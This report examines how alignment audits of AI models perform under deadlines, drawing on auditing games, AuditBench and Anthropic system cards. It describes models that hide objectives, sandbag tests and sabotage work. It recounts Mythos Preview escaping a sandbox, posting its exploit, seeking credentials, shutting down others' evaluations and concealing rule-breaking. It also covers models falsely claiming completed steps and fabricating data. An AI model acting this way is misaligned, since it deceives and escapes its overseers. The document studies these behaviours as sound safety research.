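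The lack of a population mainly limits the auditor's ability to give an all-clear. A statement that fewer than 1% of features are harmful depends on the SAE that produced the list, and another SAE trained on the same model would produce a different list. Zhou and colleagues discuss a similar problem with test cases that auditors write themselves. A failure found this way is real, though it may occur less often in use than the required minimum. If the auditor finds no failures, the result applies to the cases the auditor's method tends to produce, but not necessarily to those users will produce.

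Some internal measurements can be sampled from a population. An auditor could run a probe on 300 conversations drawn at random from a log of real use. If the probe never flags deception, the zero-failure bound limits the rate of flags in similar conversations to 1%. The auditor can turn this into a limit on deception itself only if someone has measured how much deception the probe catches. If it catches 80% of cases, the limit rises to 1.25%.

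An auditor testing a causal claim can create the necessary randomness. Suppose the auditor wants to know whether steering a suspicious feature affects behaviour differently from steering a comparable control feature. The auditor generates one answer to each prompt with each kind of steering and tosses a coin to decide their order. A judge who doesn't know the order guesses which answer came from the suspicious feature. If the two kinds of steering have the same effect, each guess has a 50% chance of being right, even if the prompts are similar and the auditor chose them. A bet that the judge will be right 75% of the time multiplies the evidence by 1.5 for each correct guess and by 0.5 for each wrong one, so eight correct guesses in a row would bring the evidence above 20. An auditor who had to stop there could report that the feature has a distinctive effect on prompts like these, but would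 have learned nothing about untested features.

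## Timed auditing experiments

Auditors can use statistical rules to judge what their results support, but not to predict how long it will take to get results worth reporting. Researchers study that question with auditing games. They train a fault into a model, give the model to auditors who don't know what the fault is, and compare the auditors' verdicts with the truth. If the game has a time limit, researchers can measure how often auditors find the fault before the deadline.

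### Anthropic's hidden-objective game

The chocolate omelette comes from one of these games, which Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic described in March 2025 in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. They first trained a model on invented documents about 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as giving higher scores to responses with chocolate in recipes, needless decimal places, film recommendations or reminders to vote (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025, *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*). They then trained the model to exploit most of these biases and to hide that it was doing so. The model also exploited the few biases left out of this second training, so it had learned a general objective of scoring well with reward models, which a team could miss even if it listed the model's habits.

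Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective or how Anthropic had trained it. Three had the model's weights and training data, and the fourth had only black-box access. The plan allowed three days, and the researchers measured time in serial hours, meaning hours on the clock regardless of how many people were working. The three teams with full access found the objective after 1.5, 6 and 11 hours. The fourth worked for more than 14 hours and did not find it.

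The table shows the verdict on a hidden objective that each team could have justified if the release decision had come at each of three earlier deadlines.

| Deadline | Team that needed 1.5 hours | Team that needed 6 hours | Team that needed 11 hours | Team without weights or data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | Alarm | Inconclusive | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |
| 8 hours | Alarm | Alarm | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |
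| 12 hours | Alarm | Alarm | Alarm | Inconclusive |

The alarms are based on the assumption that a team could confirm its discovery and write it up in the time left, which was half an hour at the 2-hour deadline. A team with an inconclusive verdict could still have reported any odd behaviour it had confirmed, such as chocolate in savoury dishes, and said that it did not know the cause. But an all-clear would have been a miss at every deadline. The team that needed 11 hours could have corrected an all-clear given at hour 8 with three more hours of work, but it's unclear that any amount of time would have helped the team without weights or data.

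These times are rough guides at best. There were only four teams, and their access differed, so we can't tell how much of the fourth team's failure was due to access rather than skill or luck. The fastest team became a separate team only after making its discovery, so its time isn't that of a team fixed in advance. Teams also lost time on false leads, and other auditors might have lost less or more. The fastest team's 1.5-hour result doesn't show that SAEs are fast, because a simpler text search could match that team's SAE finding.

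### Later attempts on the same objective

Marks and colleagues also tried sampling text from the model outside its usual role as an assistant. In one method, the auditor writes the opening of a third-person account of an assistant's strange behaviour and the model continues it. About 11.4% of the continuations revealed information about reward-model biases. At that rate, 25 samples give a 95% chance of at least one revealing continuation. In another method, the model writes the user's next message. Only 1.2% of these samples were revealing, so an auditor would need about 250 for the same chance.

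The replication shows that 25 unrevealing samples are not good evidence against such an objective. Sheshadri and colleagues trained a different base model, Llama 3.3 70B, to have the same objective, and both methods almost never revealed it. The researchers did find an SAE feature that was active wherever the model exploited a bias, including when it gave needless decimals or recommended a film. But the feature also responded to chemistry terms and technical text, and they ran no auditing game, so they don't know whether it would have led a team to the objective. An auditor who had to stop after finding it would have a lead to report but not enough evidence to raise an alarm.

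Anthropic has since given the original task to the AI agents introduced in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*. A single agent found the root cause in 10–13% of runs, according to TAO Daily's *Anthropic unveils 'auditing agents' to test for AI misalignment*. The rate rose to 42% when another agent pooled the findings of several investigations. If runs succeed independently, four or five of them give about a 42% chance that at least one finds the answer. Running several short investigations in parallel can therefore be a good use of time when the deadline is close, if whoever combines the findings recognises the correct answer.

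*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a newer white-box tool. One language model describes an activation in words, a second tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone, and training rewards the pair for accurate rebuilding. Agents with this tool found the root cause more often than agents with the baseline tools, and could do so without the training data that all three successful human teams had. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* (Dubach, 2026) puts these agents' success rate at 12–15%, four to five times that of the baselines.

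The descriptions can also include false details. For example, one might name a king the text never mentions, although the text is about his dynasty. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims repeated across neighbouring words are more likely to be true, and they used other methods to confirm their own case studies. If an auditor has time to read the descriptions but not to confirm them, the claims in them are still hypotheses.

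### A two-hour test of a pre-deployment audit

Anthropic relies on alignment audits when it releases models, and cites them as evidence that its models are not sabotaging its research. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested whether such an audit would notice a saboteur. They ran a lighter version of the audit on five models, three of which they had trained to sabotage work at Anthropic, for instance by deleting data or breaking code. The other two were benign.

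Anthropic's internal version of Petri, run with the settings of a real audit, produced about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 starting instructions. Samuel Bowman, who has a similar role in the company's real audits, then had two hours to decide which of five models were saboteurs. The evidence was behavioural, including the models' written reasoning, and the study describes no tools for examining activations. Bowman classified all five models correctly, putting the probability of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each benign model.

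The automated auditor did much worse on its own. Its summary report and average scores pointed to only one of the three saboteurs. It had collected clear evidence against the other two, including their stated intentions to sabotage, and had scored nearly all of those transcripts correctly. But the system lost this evidence when it combined thousands of transcripts, many of which showed unrelated bad behaviour.

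An average can hide such cases. Suppose a benign model's 2,000 transcripts have an average score of 3 out of 10 for misconduct, with a standard deviation of 2. A saboteur behaves identically except in 20 transcripts, which score 10 instead of 3 and raise its average to 3.07. Two benign models would often differ by that much by chance, but sorting the transcripts by score would reveal the sabotage almost at once.

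Bowman did roughly that, reading a selection of the highest-scoring transcripts because reading all of them in two hours would have left less than four seconds for each. High scores for "bizarre" behaviour turned out to be a useful guide, as did the scores for sabotage. An auditor short of time can do the same and attach the worst individual cases to the report, so that later readers don't have to depend on the averages.

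All five models, including the benign ones, misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models do, which made the test unusually hard for the automated auditor. If the comparison had been with the released Claude Sonnet 4.5, the average scores would have exposed all three saboteurs.

In other ways the test was easy. Treutlein and colleagues did not train the saboteurs to hide, and all three sometimes committed sabotage that was clearly deliberate. If a model only did slightly poor work, no single transcript would reveal the sabotage, and the auditor would have to compare average performance across many tasks. The researchers say their automated agents have not done this effectively. The researchers also did not test saboteurs that behave well when they recognise an audit.

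Five correct answers is also a small sample. If the three saboteurs are a random sample of models like them, detecting all three is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true detection rate as low as 37%. Having no false alarms on the two benign models is compatible with a false-alarm rate as high as 78%.

### A harder game with more time

Auditors did far worse in a game run by Britain's AISI, even though they had far more time. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) asked a team of three or four people to find which of five models were sandbagging, meaning that they performed below their real ability on tests. Two were sandbagging. Two of the other three had harmless quirks, such as switching languages, that made them look suspicious.

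The auditors first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes trained to detect deception. They then had another 80 person-hours, during which they could also retrain the models. The table shows the probability they gave that each model was sandbagging.

| Model | Truth | After 160 person-hours | After 80 more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbags on many tests | 25% | 96% |
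| Oak | Sandbags on one test | 93% | 49% |
| Maple | Sound | 91% | 49% |
| Baobab | Sound | 92% | 92% |
| Yew | Sound | 95% | 95% |

A verdict counted as correct if the auditors put the probability of sandbagging at 90% or more for a sandbagger, or at 50% or less for a sound model. They got one model right at the first deadline and two at the second. The scoring rules probably led them to report more confidence than they had. Even so, their first report recommended Cedar as the only model fit for deployment.

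The probes had correctly flagged Cedar, whose deception scores were high on many tests and more consistently high than any other model's. But the probes also reacted to a harmless habit of using double negatives. The auditors couldn't separate that effect from real deception and mostly relied on prompting instead, which misled them. Taylor and colleagues later found that a closer look at which words triggered the probes could have justified somewhat more trust in them. Checking a tool before an audit starts would leave more time to use it, although these auditors had done some checking beforehand.

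Retraining exposed Cedar. After training on one correct answer to a test question, its scores rose sharply on many tests, which suggested that it had the ability all along. Retraining would probably have exposed Oak too, but the auditors ran out of time before trying it on the relevant test. When the researchers did so after the game, Oak's accuracy on that test rose by about 35 percentage points. The auditors also had no time to retrain Yew, though doing so would probably have made them less suspicious of it. More time would not so easily have cleared Baobab, because retraining could not reliably distinguish hidden ability from ordinary learning, and it raised Baobab's science score by 10 points even though the model was not hiding any ability.

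The longer audit improved the auditors' answers overall, correcting the verdicts on Cedar and Maple but reversing a correct one on Oak. How hard a fault was to detect mattered more than how many hours the auditors had. In a trial game with simpler models and only 40 person-hours, the same team caught one of two sandbagging models, moderately suspected the other, and raised no false alarms about three sound models.

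### AuditBench

Auditing games with human teams are too expensive to repeat often. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) replaced the people with an AI agent and ran it 16 times on every model with every set of tools. The benchmark has 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or favouring Russia's interests. Asking a model about its hidden behaviour does not usually reveal it.

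The agent could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it also had one extra tool. It investigated until it had written 25,000 tokens, then listed ten guesses. A run counted as a success if any guess described the planted behaviour. Three of the tools changed how the agent got text from the model. With prefilling, the agent wrote the first words of the model's answer. With user sampling, the model wrote the user's message, and with text completion, the model continued plain text. "Scaffolded" versions used a helper model to write 20 or 100 varied inputs at a time and run them all.

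| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without scaffolding | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

Every run had the same budget, so these detection rates do not show how success grows with time. The scaffolded tools give some indication of what more effort can achieve. Tool outputs did not count towards the 25,000 tokens, so one scaffolded call gave the agent up to 100 samples while using little of its budget. Without scaffolding, the agent rarely sampled that much, and in two-thirds of the runs that offered text completion, it never used the tool.

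White-box tools helped on only some models. The researchers trained each behaviour into a model using either documents describing it or example conversations, then used a weaker or a stronger method to train the model not to admit to it. On models trained with documents and the weaker method, the five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40% to 47%. On those trained with example conversations and the weaker method, the tools made almost no difference. On models trained with the stronger method, they lowered success by 3 to 4 percentage points. On the hardest group, which combined example conversations with the stronger method, no tool of any kind improved on ordinary chat by more than about 2 points.

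Some tools had much larger effects on particular models than these averages suggest. In one group, the agent found a model's hostility to AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone. With SAE features, several of which concerned regulation and governance, it succeeded in 8. With activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, it succeeded in 14. With two of the scaffolded black-box tools, it succeeded in 15. No white-box tool helped the agent discover that another model gave Anthropic's researchers only praise, but with scaffolded user sampling it found this behavior in 14 or 15 runs out of 16.

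A tool could produce good evidence without helping the agent. Models steered towards honesty often confessed to faults they did not have, and the agent used its budget investigating these confessions. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the model only about a third as often as agents without them, and half of those with summaries used their questions to test ideas from Petri. One model cheated on programming tasks by hardcoding the expected answers, and the SAE listed a feature about the input and output formats of programming problems. The agent had this evidence before the deadline but no hypothesis to make sense of it, so it asked general questions about coding and missed the cheating.

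The agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model well behind the best, and a stronger one might use the tools better. But the scoring was generous, since a developer could not rely on an auditor's ten guesses if nine were wrong. Every model in the benchmark has a planted behaviour, so the results don't measure how often the agent would wrongly flag a sound model.

### Audits of medical models

White-box tools also gave mixed results in the medical audits reported in *How to train your model organism*, where agents had 15 turns to find a planted bias. All three tools tested helped agents find a racial bias, but steering made agents worse at finding an age bias. Agents without white-box tools did better on models whose written reasoning mentioned the bias more often.

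*Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (Liu and Yang, 2026) tested a much stronger agent, GPT-6 Astra, on a much easier kind of model. Liu and Yang trained models to predict death or disability after a stroke from 25 facts about a patient, then planted a flaw in each of 24 copies, such as reversing the effect of a known risk factor. The agent could only query the models. The median audit took 16 minutes, and the agent found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. A script written for the task by people who knew what kinds of flaw to expect found all 24.

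The agent also reported many other problems. A program could check about 11 of these reports per run, and 60% of those failed the check. Most of the failures described something that was present in the model but too small to count, while 15% of all the checkable reports described something the researchers could not find in the model at all. So a detection rate of 96% came with more unconfirmed reports than confirmed ones. Checking the reports required only further queries, and an auditor with a deadline would do well to keep some time for it. In the two neural networks where Liu and Yang tested access to the weights, the agent's description of each network was almost equally accurate with and without it.

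### What a detection rate covers

An auditor can use results from an auditing game to estimate how much a fruitless search should lower their suspicion of a model. Suppose an auditor with access to a model's weights and training data thinks there is a 10% chance that it has a hidden objective about as hard to find as the one in Anthropic's game. Three teams in that game had the same access, and one had found the objective by hour 2 and two by hour 8. If the auditor is as likely to succeed as those teams were and never finds an objective that isn't there, finding nothing lowers the 10% to about 7% after 2 hours and to just under 4% after 8.

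By hour 12 all three teams had succeeded, and the same calculation gives a probability of zero. Three teams are too few to support that figure. If the detection rate is instead 37%, the lower limit for three successes out of three, the probability is 6.5%. People deciding on a release can use such a detection rate, but they need to know how many audits it came from.

The models in these experiments may not resemble the one an auditor has to assess. Researchers usually plant a fault by training on a narrow set of examples, which may leave clearer traces inside the model than a fault that develops gradually. In *AuditBench*, where the same 14 behaviours were planted in each group of models by different methods, success averaged over the tools ranged from 51% on the easiest group to 22% on the hardest. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether a tool that helps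 to find planted faults also helps with naturally occurring ones. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that, for hidden objectives and strategic deception, researchers know the truth only because they planted it. Auditors of a model about to go on sale have no such knowledge to check their findings against.

*AuditBench* contained a fault that nobody had planted. Sheshadri and colleagues scanned 11,060 transcripts of their agent's investigations for unintended behaviour and found that in about a fifth of them the model had continued past the end of its own answer and written the user's reply. An error in the training data for the stronger method caused this. They corrected the error, retrained the models and repeated the experiments. The agent's success rate had not revealed the problem, because the scoring compared the agent's guesses only with the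 planted behaviour. No one can calculate the scan's detection rate without knowing how many other unplanted faults it missed.

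## Audits of released AI models under deadlines

Outside these experiments, the main evidence about how audits go under a deadline comes from system cards, which include only what developers chose to report. Different developers' cards are also hard to compare because AI companies often test different things, or run the same benchmark with different tools and settings, as Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026) point out in *Model cards...collect ‘em all?*. They were writing just after a week in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all released models, which gives some idea of the competition behind the deadlines.

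Anthropic's cards from 2026 contain several frank passages about time pressure. Competitors that publish less about it may be under just as much.

### Opus 4.6 and the tests it helped to fix

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, which the company released in February, includes a short section on "evaluation integrity under time pressure". Staff had used the model extensively to debug the software that was testing it, analyse the results and fix problems under deadline. A misaligned model could exploit this arrangement, for example by falsely reporting that a test it had failed contained a bug and then changing the test so that it passed.

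Anthropic did not think this was a significant risk with Opus 4.6, for two reasons. It thought models trained by its standard methods were unlikely to have dangerous, coherent goals of their own, and it had found no evidence of such goals in this one. The second reason is partly circular, because the tests that found no evidence may have relied on code the model had edited. Evidence from testers who ran their own software would not be circular in this way, and AISI, Apollo Research and Andon Labs all tested the model before release. Anthropic expects the problem to grow, and warned that while schedules stay tight, teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand.

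One of the interpretability tools in this audit also depended on the model under study. Natural language autoencoders describe activations in words, and both halves of the tool start out as copies of that model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the tool to find cases where Opus 4.6 believed it was being tested but did not write this down. They checked their findings with independent methods, such as varying the prompts. They published the technique in May, so outsiders could not try it for the first three months after the model's release.

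Some of the tests had also stopped being informative. Anthropic had set score thresholds below which it could easily rule out that a model could do the whole job of an entry-level researcher. Opus 4.6 roughly reached those thresholds, so running the same tests for more days would not have settled whether it could do the job. The company therefore relied on general impressions and a survey of 16 employees. None of them thought the model could do the job with current or near-future tools, though some thought it might come close with powerful enough scaffolding.

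To avoid depending on such judgements, Anthropic had promised a sabotage risk report for every frontier model more capable than Opus 4.5. It published the report for Opus 4.6 on February 10, shortly after the launch. The people who decided to release the model may have seen a draft, but outsiders could not use the report to question the decision beforehand.

### The 24-hour review of Mythos Preview

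Later that month, Anthropic ran a much shorter audit for a narrower purpose. Early signs in training suggested that Claude Mythos Preview would be far more capable than earlier models, and Anthropic worried that the model might damage the company's systems. Staff could previously use a new model as soon as it passed the evaluations run during training. This time, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, the company kept the model out of internal tools such as Claude Code, where it could act as an agent, until a team had tested it for 24 hours.

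The team came from alignment, interpretability and security, and it ran about a dozen lightweight investigations in parallel. These included:

- a large automated behavioural audit, plus a second version in which the team suppressed the model's internal representations of being tested
- checks for deliberate underperformance on tests of dangerous capabilities, and for the ability to evade safeguards
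- a measurement of how much reasoning the model could do without writing anything down
- a replay of a week of real requests that staff had made to coding agents
- a review of the model's recent behaviour in training
- attempts by security specialists to get the model to steal its own weights or the company's cryptographic keys

The team found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals and recommended going ahead. The model refused to steal weights or keys even under pressure. The team also saw warning signs: the model was better than its predecessor at completing covert side tasks without alerting a monitor, and it sometimes claimed to have carried out steps it had not or submitted mathematical proofs it had identified as wrong. Research leaders reviewed the recommendation, and internal use began on February 24.

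The review missed the most serious problems. During internal use and testing, Anthropic recorded a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all involving early versions of the model. A simulated user asked one version to escape from a sandbox (a sealed-off computer) and send a message to the researcher. It did so, then posted details of its exploit on several public websites without being asked. Other versions searched the computer's memory for credentials they were not supposed to have. When a researcher asked one version to stop a single evaluation, it shut down every user's similar evaluations despite specific warnings to be careful. In less than 0.001% of interactions, the model appeared to recognise that it was breaking a rule and tried to hide what it had done.

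A day of sampling could not have ruled out events this rare. An auditor needs about 300,000 random interactions for a 95% chance of seeing something that happens once in 100,000. Anthropic's monitoring found clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million Claude Code transcripts, and even at one in a million the auditor would need about three million. Anthropic generated tens or hundreds of thousands of targeted test transcripts over the whole alignment assessment, which took many hundreds of hours of expert time. A month of the same tests would probably not have been enough either, unless the testers had found situations where the model misbehaved much more often.

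Anthropic later looked into why the review had missed these problems. Its automated auditor was poor at simulating the very long working sessions in which the worst behaviour occurred. Only a small group tested the model, so they used it for fewer kinds of task than it would handle in normal use. The short window also encouraged the team to look for blatant failures. Only this last problem was mainly due to a lack of time. A longer review with the same tools and few testers would still have lacked long, varied sessions, so the company is working on tests that run inside the software its staff use. It also plans to rehearse future reviews on earlier versions of a model, so that technical faults take up less of the 24 hours.

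The review's verdict held up if it is read as "no evidence of coherent misaligned goals." After investigating the incidents, Anthropic was fairly confident that the model had been taking reckless shortcuts on tasks users had given it and was not pursuing a hidden goal. The verdict held up much less well if it is read as "safe to connect to our systems," and Anthropic acknowledged that it had not known how much risk these versions posed when it deployed them.

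Interpretability helped explain the incidents. While the model was hiding what it had done, features associated with concealment, strategic manipulation and avoiding suspicion were active, even where its written reasoning was ambiguous. Anthropic took this to mean that the model knew its actions were deceptive. This affects what to fix, because training a model not to hide its mistakes is different from training it not to make them.

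White-box tests also suggested that, in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural test suite, Mythos Preview privately considered whether it was being tested. Given its other evidence, Anthropic judged this rate low enough to say that it understood the model's behaviour reasonably well. Anthropic had not applied the method to earlier models, so nobody could tell whether the rate had risen or fallen.

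*Mythos Co-evaluated Opus 4.7* (2026), a commentary on the next system card, claims that this figure alone was enough to stop the model's general release, but Anthropic said it limited the release to selected partners largely because the model could find and exploit serious software vulnerabilities. Anthropic also considered the model the best aligned it had trained. So this is not an example of a developer holding back a model because of an unresolved interpretability finding.

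### An unexplained result in Opus 4.7

On April 16, nine days after publishing the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7. By then white-box testing had become routine. According to *Mythos Co-evaluated Opus 4.7*, researchers chose SAE features for concepts such as deception, unsafe behaviour and distress, picked out training transcripts in which those features were in the top 1% of activity, then grouped and read them. They found a handful of cases of the model cheating on tasks, and a feature for spin and misrepresentation that became active when the model changed a correct answer because a user objected. Anthropic considered none of this unusually concerning compared with earlier Claude models.

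In another experiment, researchers suppressed three directions in the model's activations that are linked to recognising a test. Deception and important omissions increased slightly more than in previous models, though Anthropic called the overall effect modest. In some transcripts, the model made up data or claimed to be human. In one, it inserted a fake vulnerability into a codebase after failing to find real ones. Anthropic described the results as "moderately concerning" because part of the model's apparent honesty might depend on circumstances that resemble a test.

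Such a result has at least two possible explanations. The model may be more honest when it detects a test, in which case ordinary tests overstate how honest it will be with users. Or the suppressed directions may also carry something else, such as general caution, so that removing them makes the model behave worse for reasons unrelated to testing. To distinguish these explanations, auditors can suppress unrelated directions by the same amount and see whether honesty falls as much. They can also make the test scenarios more realistic without changing the activations. Until someone has a convincing explanation, the auditor can report that the intervention increased deception on these tests, but not that the model deceives users outside tests or that it is honest with them.

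Mowshowitz, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, leans towards the first explanation. He notes that the rate of deception stayed low in absolute terms, but thinks the model is "meaningfully inhibited" by a wish not to get caught. He also reports that a training error exposed the model's written reasoning to the reward process in 7.8% of episodes, and that the same error affected Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. Rewarding a model on its written reasoning can teach it to leave out whatever the graders dislike, and this is a reason to give that reasoning less weight and evidence from the model's internals more.

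Anthropic put the finding in the card's executive summary and released the model. Its announcement, *Claude Opus 4.7*, described the model as "largely well-aligned and trustworthy, though not fully ideal in its behavior". *Mythos Co-evaluated Opus 4.7* objects that the company never made clear which findings block a release and which it can just disclose. The commentary's comparison with Mythos Preview is weak, because it depends on the mistaken claim about the 29% figure. But the objection is a good one, because people with a launch date to meet will find it easy to call an increase in deception modest if nobody decided beforehand how large an increase would be too large.

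#### The review by Mythos Preview

Anthropic also gave Mythos Preview a near-final draft of the card's alignment section, along with relevant internal Slack discussions, and asked whether the draft misrepresented the state of the company's investigations or left out important concerns. The model's answer, which the company printed in full, called the section "a fair summary" but described some of the opening bullet points as milder than the details further down. The model also wrote that the assessment "was assembled under real time pressure", that its writers would have liked more time to explain the results on evaluation awareness, and that they had less evidence from internal use than for some earlier releases.

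The Mythos Preview incidents suggest that the review's last point, the shortage of evidence from internal use of Opus 4.7, is as important as the time pressure. Internal use had revealed Mythos Preview's worst behaviour, so the shortage left Anthropic with less of the kind of testing that had worked best two months earlier.

The review is good evidence on whether the draft matched Anthropic's internal discussions. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic did not ask the model whether those discussions had reached the right conclusions, so the review would miss a mistake that appeared in both. Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, argues that outsiders can trust such a review more easily than a company's own judgement of a messy question, because to fake it the company would have to lie outright about what the model wrote. This is an advantage when the underlying documents are secret.

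Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, suggested giving the reviewer versions of the summary edited to be unreasonable to varying degrees. If it also rated those fair, its approval of the original would mean little. The test needs only a few edited drafts and some extra runs, so an auditor could do it even close to a deadline.

### What happened to findings in later models

In later cards, companies similarly report a worrying finding, release the model, and work on the problem in future versions. Anthropic released Mythos 5 despite signs that it sometimes misbehaved knowingly, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra with questions still open about the model's control over its written reasoning. Some reassurances in these cards compare a model with an earlier one, and these can be true while older problems remain. For example, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5's behaviour in multi-turn conversations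 was in line with Opus 4.8's.

*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique of the card Anthropic published in May, discusses this reliance on comparison and three other weaknesses. Monitoring a model's written reasoning misses any reasoning the model does not write down. The critique also argues that Anthropic underestimates evaluation awareness, and that the AI evaluators' agreement may reflect shared assumptions because most of them belong to the same family as the model. It concludes that some verdicts are more confident than the methods justify, but not that Opus 4.8 is unsafe.

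Anthropic did raise its estimate of risk in response to an event outside the audit. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published on September 1, raises the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". Anthropic attributed the change to greater uncertainty after disclosures of incidents involving models' behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations, but still released the models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, keeps the rating at "low".

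Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes alignment testing that now covers longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios modelled on real incidents, "though it still has limits". Long tasks were the main gap left by the 24-hour review in February. Opus 5.5 was also much less likely than other recent models to take actions that are hard to reverse. The weakness that auditors had no time to deal with in February led to better testing seven months later, but several models went on sale in between.

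### How much time outside evaluators get

A developer can begin studying a model while it is still in training, but outside evaluators have to wait for access and have sometimes had a week or less to study it.

A voluntary US framework gives the government access to leading AI models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). An executive order of June 2026 called for the framework.

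| Case or rule | Time allowed | Who set it |
|---|---|---|
| Internal review of Mythos Preview | 24 hours | Anthropic |
| Apollo Research and AISI with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | A week or less | Agreement with Anthropic |
| European code of practice | At least 20 business days for most evaluations | Commitment by developers that sign the code |
| US framework | Up to 30 days before release | Voluntary arrangement with the government |

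The European figure of 20 business days, or about four weeks, is a minimum, while the American figure of 30 days is a maximum. A company could give American testers three days and stay within that limit. In November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so outsiders cannot easily find out how long testers get.

The American arrangement may be less voluntary than it looks. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and the company could not restore them until July 1. Lawfare's article calls the result a licensing system in practice. A government that can force a withdrawal can give its auditors more time than the developer offered, although people will already have been using the model before it is withdrawn.

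Frequent releases can make these windows overlap. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on September 1 and Opus 5.5 on September 22. An evaluator who wanted 20 business days with Opus 5.5 before its release would have had to start in August, before Fable 5.1 was out. METR tested models in both releases, and then Mythos 5.2, which came out in November. Such evaluators may have to work on two models at once, so a rule that counts calendar days does not guarantee a set number of hours of expert work on each model.

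It also does not guarantee that the evaluators study the version the public will get. A developer could freeze the model for those 30 days, but fixing anything the evaluators find would then mean starting the 30 days again.

### Retesting until a model passes

Developers test many versions of a model, called checkpoints or snapshots, before releasing one. When a version fails, they change the training and test again. If they stop as soon as a version passes, this stopping rule weakens the evidence from the final test, just as repeated looks at the data weaken a p-value.

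Part of the problem is that a faulty checkpoint can pass by luck. Suppose a test misses a certain fault 20% of the time. If a developer tests five equally faulty checkpoints and the results are independent, there is a 67% chance that at least one will pass.

Developers try to remove the fault between tests, which helps, but retraining may remove the behaviour that the test detects and leave its cause in place. Suppose one model in ten starts with a fault, and the test detects it 80% of the time and never raises a false alarm. If a developer tests each model once and abandons those that fail, about 2% of the models that pass will be faulty.

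Suppose the developer retrains the models that fail instead. Each round of retraining removes the fault 60% of the time, changes nothing 20% of the time, and hides the fault from the test the other 20% of the time. If the developer keeps going until every model passes, just over 4% of them will be faulty. That is far better than the 10% the developer started with, so retraining was worth doing. But a model that passes after this process is twice as likely to be faulty as one that passes a single test, and readers can't tell which kind of pass they are looking at if the system card reports only the final score.

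It is hard to judge how far this applies to Anthropic. The company wrote that it adjusted Mythos Preview's training at several points with the incidents in mind, and that it runs its automated behavioural audit regularly during training. It also wrote that, apart from its review of behaviour during training, none of the assessments in the alignment section used the same tools, prompts or detailed scenarios as the training. This precaution makes it less likely that the model simply learned to pass the tests. But staff who see the audit's results throughout training can still select for a better score by keeping the changes that improve it and dropping those that don't.

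To assess dangerous capabilities in Opus 4.6, Anthropic tested several versions of the model, including some without safety training, and used the highest score any of them achieved. Under that rule, an extra test can only raise the estimate of danger, so repeated testing leads to more false alarms rather than more misses. False alarms are the safer mistake when the question is whether a model could help build a weapon.

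A developer can keep retraining and still reduce the problem by holding back one fresh test until the end. In the example, suppose this test detects the fault 80% of the time, even where retraining has hidden it. If the developer runs it once on each model that has passed the earlier testing and abandons any that fail, fewer than 1% of the remaining models would be faulty. But a company that has announced a launch date will be tempted to fix a failing model and run the test again, and the test is then no longer fresh. Outside evaluators can supply a test the developer has never seen, which is a reason to give them access to the final version even when time is short.

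System cards could also report how many versions the developer tested, what it changed after each failure, and which tests it ran for the first time on the released model. Readers could then judge how much to discount a passing result.

### Why developers release with questions open

Developers argue that the audit is only one of several protections, and they do not claim to have answered every question before a release. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, sets this argument out as a chain of claims. One is that severe, unnoticed misalignment affecting a model's behaviour in every context is "very unlikely". Anthropic bases that claim on its experience with earlier models, experiments in which it deliberately trained models to be misaligned, an analysis of how it trained the current models, and the alignment assessment itself. Its separate argument about misalignment that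 appears only in certain contexts relies on the expected harm being low and on safeguards outside the model to limit the damage.

Several moderately good arguments can add up to a strong one, but only if they don't all fail for the same reason. Suppose the chance of a problem is initially 20%, and two pieces of evidence are each four times as likely if there is no problem as if there is one. If they are independent, the chance falls to about 1.5%. If the second only repeats the first, it falls to about 6%. Evaluation awareness could weaken two of Anthropic's four arguments together, because the company's confidence in its earlier models also rests partly on tests those models might have recognised. The report lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

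Anthropic gave access to Mythos Preview in stages, first to its staff and then to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity work. It urged the partners not to use the model where a reckless action could cause harm that is hard to reverse. More recently, it has released one model in two versions. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a version for everyone, with strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, and a less restricted version for organisations that apply and pass a check. Splitting the release reduces misuse, but it does much less to address an unexplained finding such as the one in Opus 4.7, because any hidden tendency to deceive would be present in both versions.

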